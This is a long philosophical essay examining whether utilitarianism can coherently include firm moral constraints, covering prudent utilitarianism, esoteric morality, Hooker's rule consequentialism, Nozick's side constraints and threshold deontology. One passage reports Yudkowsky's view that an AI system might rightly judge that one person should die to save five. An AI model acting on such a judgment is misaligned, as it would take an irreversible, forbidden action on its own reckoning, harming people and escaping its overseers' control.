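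For any given person, some policy would do the most good, so Heathwood's complaint that no fact settles the hard cases doesn't apply here. But nobody has a record of how often they wrongly approve an act, and two prudent utilitarians who estimate that rate differently will draw the line in different places.

### When the agent is certain and nobody will find out

Opponents of utilitarianism like to remove all the uncertainty from their examples. The surgeon's case is one such example. Another standard one is a sheriff who can prevent a disaster by hanging an innocent man and somehow knows that nobody will ever discover the man's innocence.

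Hare replied that our intuitions are sound because they give good answers in common cases, so we should not be surprised when they conflict with the utilitarian answer in a very uncommon one. A utilitarian can agree that decent people would act only "with the greatest repugnance" and still think that they should act. He pointed to Bernard Williams's story of a man who can save nineteen innocent people only by shooting another innocent person. Williams told it to embarrass utilitarians, but Hare noticed that even Williams seemed to think shooting might be right.

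Yudkowsky also tried refusing the question, on the grounds that a human being can't be certain of the things the philosopher stipulates and so can't be in the imagined situation. He called this a dodge, because he thought that people are sometimes forced to make such choices. He noted that every legal system accepts imprisoning some innocent people in order to catch the guilty. He also would not be alarmed if an AI that made well-calibrated estimates and had no tendency to be corrupted by power judged that one person should die to save five, after counting the effects on any humans who found out. He expected a very intelligent system to find a better option, but he didn't think it needed the human rule.

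In *Counterexamples to consequentialism*, Chappell (2012) similarly answered that a person is probably not justified in believing that a typically disastrous act will be harmless in their own case. He thought the act could be acceptable if something really did guarantee that no long-term harm would follow.

These answers are consistent, but they give up what many people want from the restriction. On the prudent reading, the young man at his check-up is safe only because surgeons make mistakes, so his protection shrinks as surgeons get better at predicting outcomes. Someone who believes that the surgeon must not kill him, whatever the consequences, believes in a constraint, which is different from being cautious about estimates.

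Defenders can point out that many people who accept constraints would also set them aside in an extreme emergency. A commenter on Kulveit's essay said this "moderate" deontology, in which constraints have thresholds, is more common than the absolute kind. But a prudent utilitarian who accepts the stipulations of the surgeon's case can't condemn him, whereas moderate deontologists can, because they usually have larger emergencies in mind than five lives against one.

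### Can a prudent utilitarian mean it?

Suppose a utilitarian always keeps her promises because she distrusts her excuses for breaking them. One can fairly ask whether she really believes in keeping promises.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains why Hare wanted people to believe in rules that are too simple. The good done by people obeying a principle can differ from the good done by their accepting it. A principle that permits adultery when a marriage is already breaking up might do more good than a flat ban if everyone applied it correctly. But it may be better for people to accept the flat ban, because a self-deceiving seducer would convince himself that any marriage was already breaking up.

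Williams and the philosopher J. L. Mackie doubted that one mind could hold both levels of Hare's theory. To resist temptation, a person must accept the ban as a real conviction, but when she thinks critically, she can see that the ban isn't true as an absolute rule. Williams argued that convictions are a way of seeing a situation, and that nobody can see it that way while also regarding the conviction as merely a means to satisfying people's preferences.

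Hare compared the moral thinker to a battlefield commander, who can keep in mind tactical details, the aim of victory and the principles he learned in training. The encyclopedia entry accepts this comparison for rules of thumb, which a commander drops as soon as they stop helping, but finds it less convincing for principles that are supposed to make people feel guilty. Hare's Berlin story shows that someone can feel the pull of a rule while certain that it doesn't apply. The story doesn't help Hare much here, because the rule doesn't stop that person. He needs an example of someone who stays honest while certain that a lie would do more good.

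Such people may exist. A recovering alcoholic can know that one glass of wine at a wedding would probably do no harm, know that this thought is how relapses begin, and refuse every time. Nobody would call the refusal insincere just because it rests on self-distrust. But the alcoholic doesn't think drinking wine is wrong in itself. A prudent utilitarian can be sincere in the sense of having a firm intention, but not in the sense of believing that a lie wrongs the person who hears it, whatever its effects.

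### Public rules and secret exceptions

Henry Sidgwick drew a more disturbing conclusion from utilitarianism in *The Methods of Ethics*, in a passage reprinted in Pomona College's course handout *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*. He agreed that people should generally be truthful, keep promises and obey the law, but thought that exceptions might be justified for people in unusual circumstances, or for a class of people with exceptional "intellect, temperament, or character". The highly reliable person in the second row of the table would be a good candidate for such an exception.

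In a community of enlightened utilitarians, such people could claim their exceptions openly. In an ordinary community, announcing them might encourage less reliable people to make exceptions for themselves. Sidgwick therefore concluded that it can be right to do something, and recommend it privately, when it would be wrong to advocate it in public. If an act can be kept perfectly secret, it may even be right when one shouldn't recommend it to anybody. He knew that most people deny that secrecy can make a bad act good, and he thought utilitarians had strong reasons not to undermine this common view. He therefore wanted his own opinion that secrecy can make this difference to be kept "comparatively secret" too.

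Philosophers call this esoteric morality. Williams condemned it as "Government House utilitarianism", alluding to the residences of British colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They argued that consequentialism does seem to imply that an act can be right in secret and wrong in the open, and that accepting this helps explain why people may disapprove of some implications of a theory they should accept. Brad Hooker, in *Publicity in morality* (2010), agreed that secrecy can make an act right under any theory that judges all acts by their results, including acts of recommending and blaming. He noted that de Lazari-Radek and Singer also see strong consequentialist reasons for openness in most circumstances.

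Esoteric morality is a special problem for "no funny business", because people often say it to reassure others. A utilitarian who believed in secret exceptions would have good reason to give the same assurance as everyone else, so a listener learns little from it. The economist Bryan Caplan raised this suspicion about Peter Singer in *Singer and the Noble Lie*. Singer had reaffirmed his utilitarianism while asking people to give roughly 10% of their income to charity. Caplan suspects that the theory demands far more, and that Singer asked for less to avoid putting people off.

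Singer had discussed such a policy openly. In a passage from *One World* (2002) that the Pomona College handout also reprints, he wrote that we ought to advocate a milder morality if advocating a very demanding one would have worse results. Even with that disclosure, his readers have to guess whether a particular figure is what he thinks people owe or what he thinks they will tolerate.

Prudent utilitarians don't have to go as far as Sidgwick. In *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, Cholbi (2020) distinguished esoteric theories from merely indirect ones. Mill and Hare recommended that people usually think in terms of simple rules, but they were happy for everyone to know why. A theory becomes esoteric only if it implies that some people ought not to believe it. Whether utilitarianism implies this depends on how people would behave if they believed it.

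Cholbi found that consequentialists can answer most of the usual complaints about secrecy. One complaint is that it is unfair to judge people by a standard they have never heard of, and a consequentialist can answer it by declining to blame anyone who followed the public rules. Cholbi's own objection concerns the burdens that a morality places on people. Those who bear a burden know things about its weight that others can't, just as people without children can't fully know what being a parent is like. He concluded that nobody can establish that a burden is justified without putting the justification to those who bear it. A utilitarian could reply that we can ask people how heavy a burden is without telling them the theory behind it. To block this reply, Cholbi needs the stronger claim that whether a burden is justified depends partly on whether the person can accept it on reflection, which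 a convinced utilitarian will probably deny.

Sebo examines what esoteric morality would mean for effective altruism and describes three ways the movement might undermine itself. Its members might have to reason so indirectly that they lost sight of the aim of doing the most good. Sebo compares this to an astronomy club that calls itself a string theory club because string theory may lie at the foundation of astronomy. Members might also have to deceive the public, if most people who learned the movement's ideas would apply them badly. Or they might have to deceive themselves, if even the most careful efforts to do the most good tended to backfire.

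Sebo's tentative view is that effective altruism requires a moderate amount of each, as many projects do. A footballer shouldn't choose every pass by estimating its effect on the chance of winning the World Cup, but can still aim to win it and choose tactics accordingly. Keeping dangerous details about biosecurity or AI private is ordinary discretion. Large-scale deception would go beyond that, and Sebo mentions practical reasons against it, since conspiracies take a lot of resources and tend to leak. He also doubts that the project could defeat itself completely, because impartial reasoning about costs and benefits would then have to be reliable only for showing that it is unreliable for everything else.

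Chappell (2023), in *The abusability objection*, questioned whether it counts against a theory that people would do better not to believe it. Even if it doesn't count against the theory, people who promise "no funny business" want others to rely on the promise, and a doctrine of secret exceptions gives others a reason not to.

### "That is only naive consequentialism"

When someone does harm in the name of the greater good, utilitarians often reply that the person was naive and that utilitarianism, properly understood, forbade the act. Critics object that if utilitarians explain every disaster as a misapplication of the theory, no disaster can count against it.

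Kulveit favors following rules, but he too dislikes the word "naive", because it suggests that an intelligent person who has thought hard for a few hours must be safe, whereas he thinks all consequentialist reasoning in human brains is badly limited. In a note added after the collapse of FTX, he wrote that confused consequentialist reasoning doesn't feel confused from the inside. He was most prone to it himself when he felt surest that consequentialism was the only sensible theory.

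The reply that a fraudster miscalculated is a good answer to a critic who asks whether utilitarianism approves of some fraud, because misjudging a fraud's results doesn't show that the theory favours it. But it is a dodge if the critic asks whether it is safe for people to believe in utilitarianism. Their mistakes are the evidence on that question, so a defender can't dismiss them.

Mill addressed the question about safety when he responded to critics who said a utilitarian would treat his own case as an exception whenever he was tempted. He replied that every moral system sane people have believed recognises conflicting considerations, and so gives people material for excuses. He thought utilitarians at least have a common standard for settling conflicts between rules, while others end up relying on their own desires. This is a reasonable point against someone with several unranked duties,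 but a weaker one against someone with a flat ban on theft. To excuse a theft, that person has to convince himself that he isn't stealing, while a utilitarian only has to convince himself that the theft will turn out well, which may be easier.

A defender of utilitarianism can do better by saying in advance what prudence forbids, because calling decisions "prudent" only once they have turned out well explains nothing. If prudent utilitarians announce that nobody should deceive investors, however good the cause, outsiders can check whether they follow this rule and whether it works.

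The label can also be too harsh on people who have good reasons to break a rule. Some biases favour keeping rules. Someone proud of never lying may refuse to tell a lie that would save another person, perhaps to protect a flattering image of themselves. Yudkowsky imagined creatures who overestimate the harm their self-interested acts do to others. They would need the rule that "the ends do not prohibit the means", or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up somebody else's oxygen. Humans are not like that in general, but they may be a little like that about particular rules.

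Mill and Hare both thought that some lies are right, so a prudent utilitarian has to know when distrusting his own reasoning is a mistake. The traveller at the Berlin Wall, for example, would have told the guards what was in his trunk if he had learned to dismiss every argument for lying as naive. Another commenter on Kulveit's essay warned that a real utilitarian has a non-trivial chance of someday having to do something seriously at odds with conventional morality. Two people could accept everything Mill and Hare wrote about rules and still disagree about whether a particular situation required this.

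## Can the best general rules tell us what is forbidden?

Rule consequentialists judge acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. They can define "funny business" as whatever those rules forbid, without drawing up a list by hand.

Prudent utilitarians follow rules too, but only as a way of making decisions. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, illustrates the difference with an everyday lie. A boss asks an employee whether he left work early yesterday. He did, nobody saw him go, and the truth will annoy her and cause tension. Suppose a lie would have slightly better results. A prudent utilitarian wants people to have the habit of honesty, so she would advise the employee to tell the truth, and then have to admit that telling it was wrong. Hooker finds it strange to condemn an act that someone chose by the very method the theory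 recommends. He puts the rules into the criterion of rightness instead, so the honest answer is right because the best rules forbid lying in a case like this.

The best rules would also forbid the surgeon's operation, since a code that let surgeons kill healthy patients would make people afraid of hospitals.

### Hooker's code

Much of the recent debate concerns the version of the theory in Hooker's book *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). On this version, an act is wrong if the ideal code forbids it. The ideal code is the set of rules that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere in each new generation internalised it. Value here means well-being, with some extra weight for the worst-off. If several codes tie for the greatest expected value, the one closest to conventional morality determines which acts are wrong.

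A person who has internalised a rule against theft is disposed not to steal, feels guilty if she does, resents other people's thefts and thinks these reactions are justified. Hooker counts all the results of people internalising the rule, including how safe they feel, and not only the thefts it prevents.

Hooker uses "overwhelming majority" to mean about 90%. If he assumed that everyone accepted the code and always obeyed it, the code would need no rules about punishment, because there would be nobody to punish. In *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, Hooker and Fletcher (2008) defend 90% as a compromise. It is close enough to 100% to fit the idea that moral rules are for the whole of society, but it leaves enough people who don't accept the code that the code needs rules for dealing with them.

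Teaching a code also burdens both the teachers and the learners. *Rule Consequentialism*, Hooker's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares two imaginary codes. Once people accept them, the simple Code A is worth n and the more demanding Code B is worth n + 5. But getting a new generation to internalise them subtracts 1 from A's value and 7 from B's, so A is better overall, at n − 1 against n − 2. Hooker imagines the pupils as children who have no moral code yet. Otherwise, the difficulty of talking sexists out of their sexism would count against a code that treats women as equals.

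Hooker expects this kind of comparison to favour rules against attacking people, stealing, breaking promises and lying, along with duties to one's own children and friends and a general duty to help others. He adds a rule that people must prevent disasters, even if they have to break another rule to do it.

Hooker's code also changes the "utilitarianism" half of the phrase. Someone who follows it must avoid the forbidden acts, but she doesn't have to do as much good as she can within those limits. She may favour her friends, and her duty to help strangers stops once her sacrifices over a whole life are "significant", because the burden of teaching nearly everyone to give more would outweigh the benefits. She may give more, but if she thinks everyone ought to do the most good possible within the rules, she disagrees with Hooker.

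### The lawn

In 1965, the philosopher David Lyons argued that theories like this collapse into judging acts one at a time. As J. J. C. Smart summarised the argument in his book with Williams, whenever breaking a rule would have the best results, we could improve the rule by adding an exception for that kind of case.

In the example of walking on the grass, suppose that 1,000 people would each gain 1 unit of well-being by cutting across a lawn, but that if more than 100 cross, the grass dies and 5,000 units are lost. The rule "Everyone may cross" produces 1,000 − 5,000 = −4,000 units, and "Nobody may cross" produces 0. "Cross unless 100 people already have" produces 100, so it is the best of the three rules.

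But a utilitarian would have arrived at the same behaviour without any rule. Each of the first 100 people gains 1 unit and harms nobody, so each should cross. The 101st would gain 1 unit and destroy 5,000, so she should walk round. If we keep adding exceptions wherever they help, the rules will eventually require the act with the best results in every case, and rule consequentialism will be a more complicated statement of a simpler theory. Smart went further. He suspected that, because nobody can foresee every situation, the only rule sure to fit them all would be "maximize probable benefit", which is the utilitarian principle itself.

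Hooker replies that people have to learn and live by these rules. Suppose teaching people to keep off the grass loses 10 units, and teaching them to keep count and settle arguments about who was the hundredth loses 150. The rule to keep off yields −10 and the counting rule yields 100 − 150 = −50, so the cruder rule is better. It forbids even the first person from crossing, though she would gain 1 unit and harm nobody, so it isn't equivalent to judging each act by its results.

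Exceptions also make it easier for people to deceive themselves, which worried Hare. And people will feel less secure about their property if their neighbours accept many exceptions to the rule against theft.

Hooker needs this second point to answer Smart, because "maximize probable benefit" is about as short as a rule can be. That rule would be a bad code because people are ignorant and biased in their own favour, and they know that others are too. Hooker thinks people who lived by it would have to put much of their effort into protecting themselves, and could hardly rely on one another's promises.

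His reply stops the collapse if we judge rules by the results of people accepting them, not of obeying them perfectly. But the number of exceptions then depends on practical details. The counting rule becomes the better one once the burden of teaching it falls below 110 units, so installing a cheap turnstile to do the counting could change which acts are wrong.

### Rule worship

Smart accused rule utilitarians of "rule worship". Like those who press the incoherence objection, he asked why people who care about happiness should keep a rule when they know that breaking it would do more good. He thought it irrelevant that keeping the rule is best in most cases, since this case is an exception. He also thought it irrelevant that things would go worse if everybody broke the rule, because some people can break it while others keep it, as when one person crosses the lawn at dawn and the other 999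 don't follow her.

Hooker uses his disaster rule to answer the most alarming form of this charge, in which someone keeps a trivial promise while people die. He accepts that his code will still sometimes require an act that does slightly less good. He denies that this is irrational, because a person's basic moral aim can be to act in ways she can defend impartially, and following impartially justified rules may achieve that.

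This defence suits Hooker better than it suits most people who say "utilitarianism, but no funny business", because his case for the theory doesn't start from a commitment to good results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes that the defence looks weaker for anyone whose case does. Smart's question is therefore fair to ask of people who begin by wanting to do as much good as possible. The philosopher Susan Wolf has suggested that the greatest good can be the point of having a morality without being the point of one's own life, but some of these people have made it the point of their lives.

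### When other people ignore the rules

Suppose 101 people have already crossed the lawn and the grass is dead. Under the rule "Keep off the grass", the other 899 must still walk round, so each gives up a unit of well-being for nothing. Lyons objected that requirements like this are unfair. Portmore (2015), in *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism*, argues that we don't always have sufficient reason to do what the ideal code requires. If he is right, either rule consequentialism is false or we sometimes lack sufficient reason to do what morality requires.

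Obeying a rule that others ignore can also be disastrous. The British philosopher Derek Parfit used the example of pacifism. If everyone refused to use violence, the world would be peaceful, so a ban on all violence would do very well if we judged rules by what would happen if everyone followed them. In the actual world, the ban would stop those who obeyed it from defending the weak against killers. A country that disarmed alone would face a similar problem.

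Adding "unless someone else is violent first" doesn't help. As Podgorski explains in *Wouldn't it be Nice*, if everyone complies, nobody is violent first, so the test can't distinguish between instructions for that situation. "Never use violence, unless someone else does first, and then kill as many people as you can" would score exactly as well as pacifism.

This is a reason for Hooker to assume 90% acceptance. If one person in ten may be dangerous, a code that permits self-defence will do better than pacifism. But Michael Ridge thinks any fixed percentage is arbitrary, and he proposed averaging a code's results over every level of acceptance from 0% to 100%. Hooker and Fletcher reply by comparing two codes. One produces 100 units whether 1%, 50% or 100% of people accept it. The other produces −10 at 1% and at 50%, but 323 at 100%. The second code has the higher average, 101, although it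 does harm at two of the three levels. Parfit wanted rules that do best at every level. Holly Smith, in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, considered comparing codes at the level of acceptance that suits each one best, but she rejected all the versions she examined.

Podgorski thinks that no choice of percentage can solve the problem, because under all these tests, what one person should do depends on a world she can't bring about. He imagines a device that produces endless good things if everyone follows the rule "do a jumping jack at noon", and a second device that destroys the universe if anyone does a jumping jack at noon when not everyone follows the rule. Hooker's 90% doesn't remove the difficulty, since we can change the story so that the first device needs only 90%.

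Hooker's disaster rule would presumably stop anyone from setting off the second device. But Smith, discussing more ordinary cases, points out that a critic can reduce the harm until it no longer counts as a disaster. The disaster rule then doesn't apply, and the code still requires a pointless or harmful act.

Perl, in *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, replies that one of two kinds of objection based on ideal worlds begs the question. Critics would beg the question if they assumed that an act's results in the actual world settle whether it is right, since rule consequentialists deny this. But the pacifism case doesn't need that assumption, because many people who aren't utilitarians think it right to defend a child from a murderer.

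A more promising repair is to write rules that mention what other people are doing. Parfit suggested a rule against making sacrifices that would do no good. Smith found that such conditional rules can make it impossible to say how good a code is. Three factories stand on a river, which stays healthy if no more than one of them dumps its waste there. The others must burn their waste, which costs more. A code requires each owner to burn if exactly one of the other two dumps, and to dump otherwise. All three owners obey the code if they all dump, which ruins the river. They also all obey it if one dumps and two burn, which keeps the river healthy. So there is no single answer to what would happen if everyone followed the code. The lawn example avoids this problem only because people arrive one at a time and can count.

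These problems mostly affect rules about self-defence and shared burdens. As Hooker and Fletcher observe, we think it wrong to kill innocent people whether or not others accept good rules. Someone who mainly wants "no funny business" to rule out murder can therefore accept much of this criticism. A ban on lying may be harder to defend this way, because many people feel free to bluff when bargaining with habitual liars.

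### How large is a disaster?

Hooker relies on the disaster rule to answer several objections, so it matters what counts as a disaster. He can't let people break a rule whenever that would do a little more good, because his theory would then collapse in the way Lyons described. Breaking the rule has to do far more good than keeping it, and how much more depends on which rule it is.

Hooker gives a death or long-lasting misery as an example of a disaster that would justify breaking a minor promise. Preventing five deaths can't be enough to justify killing an innocent person, or the surgeon would be allowed to operate. So the threatened disaster must be worse to justify killing than to justify breaking a promise, with lying and theft perhaps somewhere in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts that rule consequentialists may need to be clearer about this.

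Christopher Woodard has argued that people already have a reason to prevent harm, and that the disaster rule marks when it outweighs the reasons against lying, stealing or hurting someone, rather than giving them an extra reason. This account is tidier, but it doesn't locate the point at which the reason to prevent harm becomes strong enough. Fiona Woollard argues that some vagueness about that boundary doesn't weaken the theory.

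Rule consequentialists can at least look for the boundary by asking which version of the disaster rule it would be best for people to internalise. A low standard would prevent more harm when people judged their situation correctly, but it would give liars and thieves more excuses. A very exact standard would be hard to teach. Children can learn "not unless something terrible would happen", but probably not a list of how many lives must be at stake to justify each kind of crime.

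The best version of the rule may therefore be vague. If so, it gives no verdict in some cases, and even a theorist who knew everything about the results of every code couldn't supply one. Hooker accepts similar vagueness in the limit on self-sacrifice, as a drawback that comes with flexibility. That may be sensible moral teaching, but it leaves his code not fully determinate.

### Would two rule consequentialists write the same code?

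If two well-informed rule consequentialists separately wrote out the ideal code, their main rules would almost certainly match. Both codes would forbid attacking, robbing and deceiving people in ordinary circumstances, because people do badly in societies where everyone feels free to do these things. This already improves on the bare phrase "no funny business", because both theorists can explain why they forbid fraud and what evidence would persuade them to drop a prohibition.

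The two theorists would be less likely to agree about exceptions. Hooker and Fletcher admit that comparing codes involves an enormous amount of "vagueness, imprecision and guesswork". Sometimes one code would in fact do better, even if neither theorist knows which. Hooker's appeal to conventional morality helps if both theorists think that two codes are equally good, but not if each is confident that a different code is best.

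Even if the theorists could predict the results of every code they described, they could still disagree because they might describe the test differently. One may imagine that the people who reject the code are selfish, and the other that they follow conventional morality. Podgorski illustrates why such details matter with a rule that the richest 10% must give half their income to charity. If 90% of people accept the rule, its results depend heavily on whether the other 10% are the richest or the poorest.

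Smith worked out a case in which the choice of assumption reverses the ranking of two codes. One person accepts the code and another rejects it. Code 1 requires an act worth 100 units. Code 2 requires an act worth 90, which is also the selfish act. The act that conventional morality requires is worth 10. The person who rejects the code suffers 5 units of guilt, plus 25 units of social disapproval if others can see that he isn't following it.

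| What the person who rejects the code does | Total under Code 1 | Total under Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts selfishly | 100 + 90 − 30 = 160 | 90 + 90 − 5 = 175 |
| Follows conventional morality | 100 + 10 − 30 = 80 | 90 + 10 − 30 = 70 |

Code 2 is better if he is selfish, and Code 1 is better if he is conventional. Smith saw no principled way to choose between such assumptions, and no reliable way to find out what people who reject a code would do. She concluded that rule utilitarianism would fail unless someone solved this problem.

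That may be too pessimistic. Tim Mulgan and others judge a code by the results of teaching it to everyone, including the effects of some people rejecting or misunderstanding it. Nobody then has to pick a percentage, because theorists predict how many people would reject the code and how they would behave. The predictions would still be very uncertain, and two theorists could easily make different ones.

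They might also disagree about whether everyone should have the same code. Hooker wants one set of rules for 1960s Michigan and 1960s Mississippi, even though a non-racist code would have been harder to teach where more people had already accepted a racist one. Some other rule consequentialists think the right code can vary between societies.

The charity director's choice shows how far the two theorists could agree. Misleading donors would save 4 more lives than an honest campaign. One theorist might argue that the director may mislead donors, since preventing even a single death can justify breaking a promise. The other could reply that effective charities always have lives at stake, so an exception for saving lives would allow all of them to mislead people, and donors would stop believing their appeals. The second argument is better because the test is what would happen if nearly everyone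 accepted the exception.

Killing one person would save 990 more lives than the honest campaign. Both theorists could agree that 990 deaths are a disaster and still disagree about whether people would be better off with a code that permits killing an innocent person to prevent them. To settle the disagreement, they would need to know how often people would wrongly believe they were in such a situation, and how much everyone else would fear becoming the victim.

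## Can real constraints be added to a utilitarian core?

The two rule consequentialists had to estimate how often people would abuse the exception before they could decide whether the charity director may kill one person. Someone who thinks killing is simply forbidden doesn't need that estimate. On this reading, "no funny business" forbids certain acts even when everyone agrees that they would save more lives.

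The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes a mixed theory that closely fits this reading, in which constraints govern the cases they apply to and consequentialist reasoning governs the rest.

### Nozick's side constraints

Robert Nozick gave constraints of this kind their best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that people have rights, and that each right places a "side constraint" on everyone else. If a woman has a right to life, other people may pursue their own goals but may not kill her in doing so.

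Treating rights as side constraints differs from making respect for rights a goal. Nozick used the phrase "utilitarianism of rights" for a view that treats violations of rights as bad results to be minimised. Suppose a mob will murder five innocent people unless the sheriff hangs one innocent man. Someone who wants to minimise violations would tell the sheriff to hang him, because one murder is fewer than five. According to Pomona College course notes on Nozick, a sheriff who accepts side constraints faces no dilemma, because he must not hang the man and has no duty to save the others, though he may save them in a way that violates nobody's rights.

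The last point shows how far Nozick was from utilitarianism. He thought people's basic rights were rights against interference, with no matching right to help. Someone who wants a utilitarian core must therefore take his constraints but reject his view of what people owe each other within them. She may not want all of his constraints either, because Nozick thought the state should not redistribute income, and few people who say "no funny business" mean to rule out redistributive taxes.

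A person may sensibly accept some pain at the dentist now to avoid worse pain later. Utilitarians apply the same reasoning to society, so that one person's loss is worthwhile if it spares others a greater one. In his case for side constraints, Nozick objected that society isn't a person who gets something back for the sacrifice. One person loses, other people gain, and "no moral balancing act can take place among us".

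The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* replies that utilitarians don't have to believe in a social super-person. They can say that it is always rational to reduce total burdens, and that a trip to the dentist is the special case in which one person bears them all.

Nozick's argument also creates a problem for anyone who wants to keep a utilitarian core. If we can't balance one person's life against other people's lives, the director has no obvious reason to prefer an honest campaign that saves 10 people to one that saves 3 different people. She can't use the argument to defend her constraints and then add up lives when she chooses a campaign. But she can accept Nozick's narrower claim that it is disrespectful to impose a sacrifice on one person for the sake of others, and still add up benefits whenever she isn't sacrificing anybody.

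### Why not kill one person to prevent five killings?

If killing is so terrible, it seems strange to refuse to kill once when doing so would prevent five other killings. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. Samuel Scheffler raised it in 1982, and Shelly Kagan pressed it later in the decade.

The most popular answer, according to *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024), is that constraints are agent-relative, which means they give each person a different aim. A father has a special reason to look after his own daughter, and he would still have it if neglecting her somehow led two other fathers to look after theirs. Similarly, the surgeon has a duty not to kill anyone himself, and he doesn't break it by failing to stop someone else from killing.

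This removes any appearance of contradiction, but critics find it self-absorbed, since the surgeon puts his own innocence ahead of five people's lives. That criticism may be unfair, because a surgeon can refuse out of concern for the young man, just as a good father thinks about his daughter and not about his record as a father. But the comparison is imperfect, because a father's relationship with his daughter explains why he owes her more than he owes other children, whereas the young man and the five patients may all be strangers to the surgeon.

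Philosophers who accept agent-relativity also disagree about whether we should violate a few rights now if that is the only way to stop ourselves from violating more later. D'Alessandro cites several who think we have a duty to do so. Others think it is forbidden.

Another answer appeals to the victim's right not to be used as a means without his consent. To see whether a plan uses someone, we can ask whether it would still work if he weren't there. Turning the trolley would save the five workmen even if the side track were empty, so the bystander who turns it doesn't use the man standing there. The surgeon would be using the young man, because the plan depends on the young man's body. This right therefore gives people the principle they wanted from the surgeon's case, one that forbids the operation but permits turning the trolley.

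The principle's verdict is more disputed when the side track loops back to the main one, so that the trolley will still reach the five unless the man's body stops it. Turning the trolley would then use him to save them, so the principle forbids it. A deontologist who thinks it is permissible to redirect an existing threat can still turn the trolley. This deontologist and someone who follows the principle agree about the surgeon and the original trolley, but their reasons lead to different rules.

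A right against being used doesn't solve the puzzle by itself, either. If somebody else is about to use five people as means, we can still ask why it is wrong to use one person to stop them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology suggests that defenders of such rights should make them agent-relative too.

The same entry mentions the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that some rules give people a reason to obey and also exclude other reasons from consideration. For example, an examiner may know that a student will lose her scholarship if she fails. Her friends should care about that, but the examiner must ignore it when he marks her paper. Perhaps a surgeon must similarly ignore the benefits of killing a patient. Someone still has to explain why the rule against killing excludes those benefits. In the examiner's case, the natural explanation is that marks would become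 useless if examiners considered such things, which is an argument from results.

Some philosophers instead deny that five violations are worse than one, since no single person suffers all five. But by the same reasoning, five deaths don't seem worse than one. If the trolley were heading for one man, there would be no reason not to turn it towards five. Anyone whose theory has a utilitarian core has to reject that conclusion.

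None of these answers contradicts itself, but none fully explains why the constraint holds. The encyclopedia entry calls the puzzle "a huge thorn in the deontologist's side". A deontologist might reply that every theory takes something as basic, and that utilitarians don't explain why well-being matters. That reply seems fair from someone like Ross, who expected morality to contain several basic duties, but less so from someone who says the point of morality is to make people's lives go well.

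### How many lives does it take?

Suppose a hidden nuclear bomb will kill a million people, and the only way to find it is to torture an innocent person. An absolutist says we still must not torture that person. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish".

Nozick's argument may not support anything so strict. Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, accuses him of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". The fact that people live separate lives might explain why we shouldn't sacrifice someone for a slightly larger total, without showing that no total could be large enough.

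Many deontologists, including the legal philosopher Michael Moore, therefore accept thresholds. On the simplest version, the threshold is the same for every duty, so it would take as great a disaster to justify a lie as to justify a murder. A sliding scale avoids this by setting higher thresholds for worse acts, so that stepping on a baby requires more justification than stepping on a snail.

Alexander (2000) argues in *Deontology at the Threshold* that thresholds are arbitrary. If the threshold for killing is 1,000 lives, it is hard to say why it isn't 900 or 2,000. A threshold also has strange implications for cases just below it. Suppose 999 people are in danger and we could save them all by killing one innocent person. Killing that person is impermissible. But if we first pull another person into danger, 1,000 lives are at stake and the killing becomes permissible.

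It is also unclear what we should do once the threshold is passed. Suppose 1,500 people will die unless we kill 1,400 others. If only consequences matter once 1,000 lives are at stake, we should kill the 1,400, for a net gain of 100 lives. Alexander complains that thresholds turn the people we could sacrifice into "expendable resources".

Johnson's *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* (2020) offers a way to resist that conclusion. On this account, the constraint still applies after the stakes reach the threshold, even though infringing it has become permissible. A moderate can then require a separate justification for each killing, so that killing one person to save 1,500 might be permissible but killing 1,400 to save them would not. The moderate can also refuse to count anyone we endangered in order to reach the threshold.

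In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore replies to the charge of arbitrariness by appealing to how stringent different duties are. If duties vary in strength, and reasons to prevent harm do too, a threshold is just the point where the reason to prevent harm becomes stronger than the duty, not something added to rescue the theory from an awkward example.

Everyday promises work this way. A person should break a lunch date to take a badly injured stranger to hospital, but not just to keep a stranger company. People don't conclude that promises are meaningless because nobody can say exactly how bad the injury has to be.

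This explains why there is a threshold but not where it is. Moderates can be confident that five lives are too few and a million are enough. In between, there may be no fact about which number is right. Someone who sets the threshold at 500 will disagree with someone who sets it at 1,000 about whether the charity director should kill.

### How much risk is too much?

Although an absolutist doesn't have to choose how many lives would justify a killing, she does have to choose how much risk of killing to allow. She can't ban every act that might kill someone, because that would ban driving to work. If she bans only acts that are certain to kill, she permits playing Russian roulette on another person.

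Suppose she bans any act with more than a 1% chance of killing someone. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, in a 2006 article on absolutist theories and uncertainty, raised a problem for such limits when a person does more than one risky thing. Take two independent acts that each carry a 0.6% risk. The chance that at least one of them kills somebody is 1 − 0.994², or about 1.2%, so her rule seems to permit each act but forbid doing both. Lowering the limit doesn't help, because for any limit above zero we can find two smaller risks that together exceed it.

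Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes a model of absolute constraints that deals with part of this problem. A person compares acts first by how seriously she can expect them to violate her duties, and considers their other results only to break a tie. Before comparing, she rounds the expected violations, so that very small ones count as zero. Suppose each killing has a weight of 1 and she rounds to the nearest 0.02:

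| Act | Expected weight | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.6% risk of killing one person | 0.006 | 0 |
| A 0.6% risk of killing two people together | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| A one-in-a-million risk of killing a billion people | 1,000 | 1,000 |

She may take the risk in the top row if it does enough good, but not the other two if she has a safe alternative. A rule that ignored all tiny probabilities would treat the bottom row like a one-in-a-million risk of killing a single person. Barrington avoids this by rounding expected violations instead of probabilities.

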